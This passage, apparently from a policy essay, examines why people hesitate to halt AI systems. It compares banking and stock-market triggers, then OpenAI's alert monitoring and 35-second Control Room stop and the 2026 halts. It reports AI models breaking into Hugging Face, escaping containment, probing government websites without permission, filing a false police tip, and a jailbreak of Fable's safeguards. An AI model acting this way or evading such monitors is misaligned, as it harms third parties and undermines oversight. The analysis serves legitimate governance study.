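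If the dissenter had known about those emails, a safety case might have forced someone to answer them. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour a more direct solution, modelled on the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished. Giving every engineer that power over a training run would cause more unnecessary halts, but pausing for an hour to check an alarm is far less disruptive than cancelling a release.

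David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that the company's problem is a lack of rules. He resigned after three and a half years and, in an essay on 3 October, blamed its culture, in which rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson wrote only days after the guidelines came out, so his experience can't show how well they work. A better test would be to count the training runs that OpenAI changes after a dissenting report, including those changed without a veto.

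## Rules that halt a system without a fresh decision

With safety cases and vetoes, somebody still has to decide under pressure whether to stop a run. An automatic trigger appeals to people who fear blame because the decision is made in advance. An engineer can tell angry colleagues that the rule required the halt, and the people who wrote the rule can say that they did so months ago with no particular model in mind. The protection is probably incomplete, since dictators in the Zurich game who let a die choose still received about two-thirds of the punishment.

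The same feature can make halts more reliable. A manager can pressure a reviewer the night before a launch, but a trigger cuts off the model before anyone can be persuaded to keep it running. Doing nothing then leaves the system off, so omission bias favours the halt.

In the earlier example of diluted blame, a holder let a system run until the chance of danger passed 51%. Suppose instead that a failed test halts the system automatically, and that only a named person can lift the halt, in writing. If the system then does harm, investigators will identify that person at once, so *M* returns to 19. The same person gets little blame for leaving the halt in place, because the rule caused it. If *F* falls to 0.2, they lift the halt only when the chance of danger is below about 1%, although the public would want it lifted whenever the chance is below 5%. A trigger can therefore lead to too many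 halts instead of too few. If nobody records who lifted the halt, *M* stays diluted and the rule achieves little.

### Prompt corrective action in US banking

US bank regulators have worked under a rule of this kind since 1992. In the early 1980s, high interest rates left many savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, owing more than they owned. Their regulators let them stay open by cutting the minimum capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses first) from 5% to 3% and accepting accounting that hid losses. Owners with nothing left to lose then had good reason to gamble, because the government insured their depositors. The episode cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

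The economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor argued in 1993 that regulators who care about their reputations close failing banks too late, because a closure suggests that they supervised the bank badly. Politicians also interfered. In 1987, five senators who had benefited from donations raised by Charles Keating, the owner of Lincoln Savings, met the regulators examining it. Soon afterwards, the examiners recommended seizing Lincoln, but the government waited until April 1989 to do so. Lincoln's failure cost about $3 billion.

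Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. The table simplifies the original thresholds and leaves out other ratios that banks had to meet.

| Category | Capital | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
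| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Must submit a plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators must do more, such as forcing the bank to sell shares or merge |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators must take control of the bank within 90 days, unless they document a better alternative |

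The last step still allows some discretion, but regulators must give written reasons for any delay, and they can't renew the exception indefinitely. This resembles the recorded override in the example above.

The thresholds seem to have influenced banks. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital after the reform without taking on more credit risk. But the procedure did poorly in the 2008 crisis. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the procedure for lack of capital and then failed had caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the procedure.

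The main fault was that the rule relied on capital, which falls only after a bank has recognised its losses. By the time a bank crossed a threshold, it was often beyond saving. Regulators had usually noticed problems with loans or management well before then and were free to act, but the auditors found that they did not do so consistently. The rule shortened the delay after a bank crossed a threshold but did little about the delay beforehand. It may even have given cautious officials an excuse to wait, though the auditors did not show this. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023.

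A regulator can also alter the measurement. In May 2008 the Californian bank IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. Darrel Dochow, a senior official at its federal regulator, let IndyMac count the money as though it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top category on paper. IndyMac failed in July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion. Dochow had also been among the officials in charge when regulators in Washington delayed action on Lincoln.

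### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have a much easier condition to check. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They do the same at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020. Everyone could see how far the index had fallen, so nobody had to judge whether the panic was justified.

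Keeping a halt short matters as much as measurement. If a short pause causes a fiftieth of the losses of a full halt and prevents the harm just as well, the public's threshold in the earlier example drops from 5% to about 0.1%. A company can tolerate many false alarms when each one causes so small a loss.

Even a precise trigger can go wrong if people change their behaviour to avoid it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January. The second closure came after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the rule could stop them. A product team that expects a test to halt its model has a similar reason to launch before the test.

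Trading also restarts automatically. A market may calm down in 15 minutes, but a dangerous AI model will be just as dangerous after a pause, so someone has to decide whether to restart it. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted all frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then reviewed the halted jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

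### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies have written rules similar to the banking thresholds, but based on dangerous capabilities instead of capital. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight do so for halting development. Meta, for example, says it will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company can't reduce the danger. The count includes an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced.

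The thresholds vary in how much judgement they require. xAI and Magic rely heavily on scores in standard tests, whereas Microsoft prefers verbal descriptions because the science of assessing these risks is still developing. The EU's code of practice asks for measurable risk tiers. A score is harder to argue with, but it may measure the wrong thing. A verbal description can take in unexpected evidence, but someone has to interpret it and answer for the interpretation.

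The larger difference from banking is that AI companies usually write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results, whereas Congress wrote the prompt corrective action rules for others to follow.

### OpenAI's alerts and the 35-second stop

Rules about behaviour during training can be more automatic than rules about capability. In an arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt therefore leads to a halt, the opposite of what happened to Thiokol's engineers. A person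 still has to carry out the halt.

OpenAI's September guidelines allow training to pause without anyone ordering it in one situation. As 卜 describes them, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An engineer who privately wants a halt but fears ordering one can get it by not answering. The takers in the omission experiment let a clock run out to escape punishment, and the same behavior here would pause training. This would work less well for an engineer whose manager tracks response times.

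But someone can acknowledge an alert without deciding anything. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines, in which an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A rule that applies only to unacknowledged alerts would not have helped. A better rule would continue the countdown to a shutdown until someone either stops the run or signs a reason for continuing.

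In November OpenAI announced a faster way to carry out a halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a job has to get permission each time it requests output from a model. Once Control Room has marked the job for stopping, the next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

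Those 35 seconds begin when someone, or some program, has already decided. With the August targets, the whole sequence could look like this:

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring picks up suspicious activity and issues an alert | Up to 30 minutes |
| Staff check whether the alert is false | Up to 30 minutes |
| Control Room cuts off the model's output | Up to 35 seconds |

The last stage takes less than 1% of the total time, so making it instant would save almost no time if staff still needed half an hour to decide. A fast stop does help indirectly, because people can wait for slightly better evidence when they know their order will work at once. It also removes the excuse that there was no quick way to stop the job.

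OpenAI has automated the decision as well in some cases. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring system can either raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that training now takes place without internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. This is probably the best automatic trigger that any AI company has described, because whether a model has reached the internet is a question of fact, like a fall in a share price, and the company doesn't need to agree on how dangerous the model is.

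Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. This will cause some unnecessary halts that nobody ordered, but it also means that nobody can keep a model running by disabling the system. Control Room covers all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a different system with its own procedures for taking models down, so the 35-second figure does not apply to withdrawing a product from customers.

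### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

When a threshold depends on what a model could do, someone still has to judge whether the model has crossed it. For instance, Anthropic's February 2026 policy counts a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Test results can inform the judgement of whether a model meets that definition, but they can't settle it.

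Anthropic says that over its first two and a half years of using thresholds, they proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

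Anthropic treated uncertain cases as if the model had crossed the threshold and added the safeguards. This was cautious, but it still required a decision. A company that wanted to keep going could have cited the same results as proof that no threshold had been reached. Ambiguous results weaken a rule meant to work without relying on people who fear blame, because they let those people defend either decision.

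OpenAI faced the problem with a much more drastic threshold. Its Preparedness Framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In July, experts told Fortune (2026) that the models that broke into Hugging Face might already have done so.

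On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a different model, "may" have critical cyber capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller training runs and tests. The company could defend continuing some of this work, because it needed the smaller runs to check its safeguards. The framework's sentence about halting development did not trigger these measures by itself, since executives had to decide how to treat a "may", which work to stop and for how long.

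### Rewriting the rule as the threshold approaches

The people who make a rule can also change it before it becomes painful. In 1985 Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if the federal deficit exceeded yearly targets, with the goal of a balanced budget by 1991. Two years later it moved the deadline to 1993. In 1990, when the law would have forced very large cuts, Congress replaced it with a different system.

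Anthropic loosened its triggers in two ways in October 2024. Under its 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and operate autonomously would automatically require stronger safeguards. The revised policy turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought those abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. The revision also replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. This made the policy less automatic but stricter in one respect, since the company now had to argue for safety.

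The February 2026 revision went much further by dropping the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Besides the argument that a lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Nobody could say for certain when a model had crossed a threshold.
- The US government was putting competitiveness and growth first, and federal discussion of safety had made little progress.
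- One company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It chose instead to restructure the policy before reaching those levels.

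Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors building highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must match them before continuing. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise would take effect in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

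thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Blame avoidance offers one explanation for the timing, because changing a promise before it applies usually causes less anger than breaking it afterwards. Yet parts of the new policy expose Anthropic to more blame. Its published risk reports must acknowledge when the company thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A company concerned only with blame would hardly volunteer that. Anthropic's reasons are also plausible, particularly the third, since a rule that nobody can follow is likely to be broken or ignored.

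The weakness is that the company can change the rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. A company could make a threshold firmer by requiring that any loosening take effect only after a year, or never apply to models already in training. Either requirement would prevent people from loosening the threshold to rescue a launch they were worried about.

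OpenAI began rewriting its framework later relative to the danger. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. By 18 August it had evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it announced that it needed a broader approach. It said it wanted to bring its safeguards for training and release together and to reflect what future models could do and where they would operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. It also reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a general tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

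OpenAI announced stricter measures alongside the rewritten framework, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrote the framework only to escape its own rule. But it was changing its conditions for a halt while it had a model that might already have met them. Readers of the new framework can check whether it still requires OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm that a model has reached that level.

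## The halts of 2026 and who answered for them

In each of the best-known halts of frontier AI systems in 2026, officials or executives had to make the decision, and no written threshold stopped a system by itself. They usually relied on evidence that outsiders could not see.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws.

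On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

#### One signature and many participants

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the models could not stay available under these terms, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange, and thezvi quotes it in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

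Many other people contributed to the decision. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven officials who took part in the discussions, from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to a policy aide.

Officials soon said Anthropic had forced them to issue the order. An unnamed senior White House official quoted by NDTV said that they had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate and that "our hands were tied". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. This is a presentational strategy in Hood's sense, since the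 officials admitted the decision was theirs but blamed Anthropic for making it necessary.

#### What the government knew

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to her account, quoted by thezvi, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its corrections into test scripts, partly by hand. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

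Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern. Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the published accounts do not give the results.

Anthropic later gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them succeeded. This suggests that Amazon's demonstration revealed no special danger. But a bypass that gives harmless results on an easy problem might give dangerous ones on a hard problem. thezvi compares this concern to worrying about a bear that has left its cage, even if it has only eaten some flowers.

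He rejects the argument in this case and proposes an experiment to test it. People would use the bypass on real, unpatched software with flaws that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. If Fable helped them no more than the weaker models did, the bypass would not have unlocked the abilities that worried the government. This test would provide much better evidence than repeating Amazon's demonstration.

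On the public evidence, the halt was probably unnecessary. Moussouris thought the request to "fix this code" should never have led to export controls, and other security experts told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. But according to a US official, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first set of corrections inadequate. Anthropic says researchers from the Center later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

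#### Conflicting accounts

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade it to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, without details |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The flaw was minor, and other models had it too |
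| Was the release itself a surprise? | A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had not taken the release seriously enough | Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and nobody had objected |

The accounts of the warning are hard to reconcile. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic who said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a security threat. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

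Amazon's role is disputed too. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. When he did, he stressed that all frontier models worried him. The Financial Times reported that he had raised only these broader concerns. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. Amazon looks much more responsible if it volunteered the warning than if it answered a request. Some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion.

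#### Costs and criticism

Anthropic and its customers suffered most of the harm. The company had just filed to go public, and investors now had to consider that the government might switch off its products. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* reports that, according to British lawmakers, hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it went offline. Organisations using Mythos to repair their software also lost access, although the reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards.

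Critics responded within hours. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" and could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme concern for national security. Hostility was plausible because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. Others blamed Anthropic. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). thezvi thought the government's case was nonsense but that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable anyway while it argued its case.

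The order fits the earlier model of a holder who halts too readily. Officials did not lose revenue when the models went offline. If they had left Fable online and criminals had used it to attack a bank, investigators would have found that several companies had warned the government. *F* was therefore fairly low for the officials and *M* was high. But officials who sincerely thought the model was dangerous, or who wanted to punish Anthropic, might have issued the same order.

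#### How the order ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so a small part of the disruption to users continued after the halt ended. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

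The government imposed the order about a day after Jassy's call but took more than two weeks to lift it. Several agency heads gradually approved the changes, according to Axios. Each could expect blame if the model then helped an attacker, as an FDA official can for approving a harmful drug. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and to provide staff to help test them. Lutnick announced that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

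Neither side published a standard that would apply next time. Maldonado complains that the government settled the matter through private letters, without saying what triggered the order or what satisfied it. She thinks the government should have reported the flaw to Anthropic in confidence, given it a fixed time to respond, and escalated only if the repair failed. She also warns that companies may share less about weaknesses if sharing leads to a recall. The risk of a recall would also give companies another reason to prefer not to know about weaknesses.

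Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much they add to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks they help with
- how easily someone could turn them into an attack
- how easily someone could discover them

Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same, and high on the last, because asking a model to fix code is so ordinary. The two sides seem to have disagreed most about the second. With an agreed scale, Lutnick would have had to say how serious he thought the flaw was, and critics could have checked his answer.

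### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI halted its own training twice in the next three months. The August pause followed the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced the pause under the company's name. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended it on X, writing that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios.

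OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, but many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems when it made the announcement. OpenAI was also losing ground to its main rival, Anthropic. In the Chinese-language article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue from April to June at $6.7 billion and Anthropic's at more than $11.5 billion, and says OpenAI's slower growth had disappointed some investors.

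Altman said the pause would affect later releases more than the next one, and by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. So many people used it that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

The pause won OpenAI some praise. Helen Toner, a former board member, called it a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without it. Critics tended to focus on what had gone wrong beforehand. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that the company had allowed its models to conspire and escape.

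Liu quotes internet users who doubted the company's reasons. They pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the safety work was finished, and wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had simply gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. But the suspicion would make little sense if a safety pause were always more embarrassing than a technical failure, and by August safety may have become the more respectable explanation for a halt.

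#### Why Anthropic did not pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that these safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause.

This argument is reasonable if the safeguards work and staff apply them. But Anthropic's models had recently gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet. The company said this differed from an escape because the models had not broken out of a closed environment. That difference matters more for judging the models than for judging whether Anthropic could rely on its procedures.

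#### The second pause

In early September Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. A joint pause would have reduced the competitive disadvantage of pausing, which Pacing the Frontier also aimed to do.

On 20 September, OpenAI again acted alone and paused training of its latest models after one of them gained internet access it should not have had. The company had also disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months.

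OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of its new offline training environment. The models found some, including new routes to the internet, so the company had good reason to doubt its earlier containment. But OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it, so the public had no more of a standard to check than it had in June.

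### A shelved model and a suspended connection

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

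Jain explained the halt under her own name, but OpenAI did not say whether she had made the decision. Altman could have designated her to make it, or she could have been announcing his. Her job makes her an obvious person to explain test results, so the fact that she did so does not show that Altman was avoiding blame.

The delay mostly hurt OpenAI, because nobody outside the company depended on the model yet. The timing was awkward because Altman was due to address the company's annual developer conference the next day. But OpenAI's president was also due at the White House that day for the signing of the accord, and having just held back a model could help a company about to promise more safety. The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

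A smaller halt earlier in the summer affected only OpenAI's staff. Some employees trying a model designed for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused their access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored it with limits. No customer lost access to a product, which probably made the halt easier to order.

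Anthropic made a narrower change in October. On 9 October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It did not stop training or withdraw anything from customers.

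The suspension makes Anthropic's argument from August look weaker, because its safeguards had not prevented the problem. It does not prove that a full pause was necessary, since removing the connection may have been enough. The criticism Anthropic received was mainly for acting late. A Claude model had submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police's website in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

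### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring, which may have given the company a chance to prevent the breach. New York Times reporters saw the messages, and The Straits Times republished their article. The article says that executives had put the release schedule first and that OpenAI initially dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found. The company replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

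OpenAI's August announcement supports part of the employees' complaint. The company acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered most dangerous.

Whether this was a missed halt depends on what the employees wanted. They asked for better monitoring, and the published account has no mention of them asking anyone to stop a test. But if adding the monitoring would have delayed testing, the executives in effect refused a short halt. The extra monitoring also might not have caught the models in time. When staff noticed suspicious activity in June, they advised against stopping the test.

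Hindsight makes the executives' decision look worse. They may have received many other warnings that came to nothing, which would have made this one hard to pick out. That excuse is weaker for a warning about missing monitoring than for a prediction of disaster, because they could have checked at once whether the monitoring was missing.

The case fits the argument that blame for a missed halt comes late. The employees emailed their warnings months before the July breach, and the article appeared on 29 September. An executive who had delayed the tests would have had to explain the missed release date much sooner. Without the emails, outsiders might never have connected the breach to a particular warning.

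### Timing, names and penalties

The June order and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came before the models were known to have harmed the public, but both followed warnings or incidents that the decision-makers could cite. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's October suspension came after models had interfered with other people's systems, although the August pause was also a precaution against what Astra might do. No company stopped a frontier model in a calm period, when a halt would have been hardest to justify to customers and investors.

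People put their names to these halts more often than one might expect if they were avoiding blame. Lutnick signed an order, Altman defended the August pause, and Jain explained the shelved release. But the people who publicly defended a decision may not have made it. An unnamed official disclosed Trump's part in the June order, and OpenAI has not said who made the final decision on its pauses or on GPT-6.1 Astra.

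Nobody is publicly known to have lost a job or paid a fine for ordering any of these halts. Lutnick remained in office despite the criticism and stood beside Trump at the G7 summit a few days after the order. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, but said this was over their handling of sensitive information. The public blame for a halt, *F*, may therefore be lower than people with halt authority fear, at least after a widely reported incident. Pressure from investors and colleagues is harder to see, because a lost bonus or a cancelled promotion would not appear in the news.

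These cases can't show how often fear of blame prevents a halt. They come from a few months in one country and mostly involve two companies, which also reacted to each other's incidents. Much of the evidence comes from statements by the companies and unnamed officials, who all had reasons to present their own side well. Minutes of the meetings where people argued for and against a halt would be far more useful.

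There is also no public record of halts that people considered and rejected. If executives seriously discussed six halts and ordered five, fear of blame could have stopped at most one. If they discussed sixty and ordered the same five, it might have stopped dozens, but news coverage would be the same in both cases. The two employees' emails are rare evidence of a decision to continue, and they became public only because the tests ended badly.

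| Case | Who decided | Evidence | Who bore the cost | Blame and praise | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Lutnick, at Trump's direction | Amazon's report and unpublished government tests | Anthropic and its users | Critics blamed the government; officials blamed Anthropic | New filter and private agreement; access returned on 1 July |
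| OpenAI's first training pause, August | OpenAI's leadership; individuals not named | Hugging Face breach and early tests of Astra | OpenAI, through research delays | Praise from some safety advocates; doubts about motive | Training partly resumed; largest run still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | OpenAI's leadership; individuals not named | Unauthorised internet access by a model in training | OpenAI | Criticism mainly of the earlier incidents | Training resumed on 1 October with stronger containment |
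| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI; Jain announced it | Internal safety tests | OpenAI and would-be users | No known penalty | A later model came out in November |
| Live internet access in Anthropic's evaluations, October | Anthropic; individuals not named | Unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic's researchers | Police criticised the delay in reporting an incident | No public report that access has returned |
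| Warnings before the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI executives, who continued testing | Two employees' emails | Hugging Face and other organisations that the models attacked | Press criticism months later | OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the breach |

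## Protecting the people who order or call for a halt

Nobody is publicly known to have lost a job for ordering one of the 2026 halts, but people with the authority to order a halt have to act before they know how others will react. An organisation can change the reaction they expect by reducing the blame for an unnecessary halt or by making blame for a missed one more certain. Oil companies, car makers and medical researchers have decades of experience with this because stopping is a routine part of their work.

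### Stop-work authority in oil and construction

Many oil and construction companies let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe, a right known as stop-work authority. This authority usually comes from company policy or a union contract. US law protects workers who refuse dangerous work themselves, but gives them less protection if they stop someone else's.

Workers often don't use their right to stop unsafe work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* describes a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Nearly all had a stop-work policy at their workplace, yet more than 60% said they would not intervene if they saw something unsafe. The poll measured only what workers expected to do, but United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) lists deterrents that make the answers believable, including fear of dismissal,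 pressure to keep up production, unsupportive colleagues, and the experience of reporting hazards that managers never fixed.

The right can also be used to blame workers. After a fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in California in 1999, managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016), in its report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, criticises a federal rule that gives offshore workers both the "responsibility and authority" to stop dangerous work. Because workers risk criticism if they stop a job and blame if they don't, some may try not to notice the danger. Britain and Norway give offshore safety representatives powers but no duty to use them.

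Stopping is easier when someone else can finish the job. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months that one of the researchers spent at a water company, where they went out with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew, and saw this as finding the best way to get it done. Safety procedures led them to consider stopping but seldom to stop, because the next crew would have faced the same problem.

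Many of these stops had little to do with danger, because the study counted any job that a crew didn't finish as planned. Still, a withdrawal is probably easier to order at an AI company that keeps an earlier model ready for its customers than at one with no substitute.

### The cord on Toyota's production line

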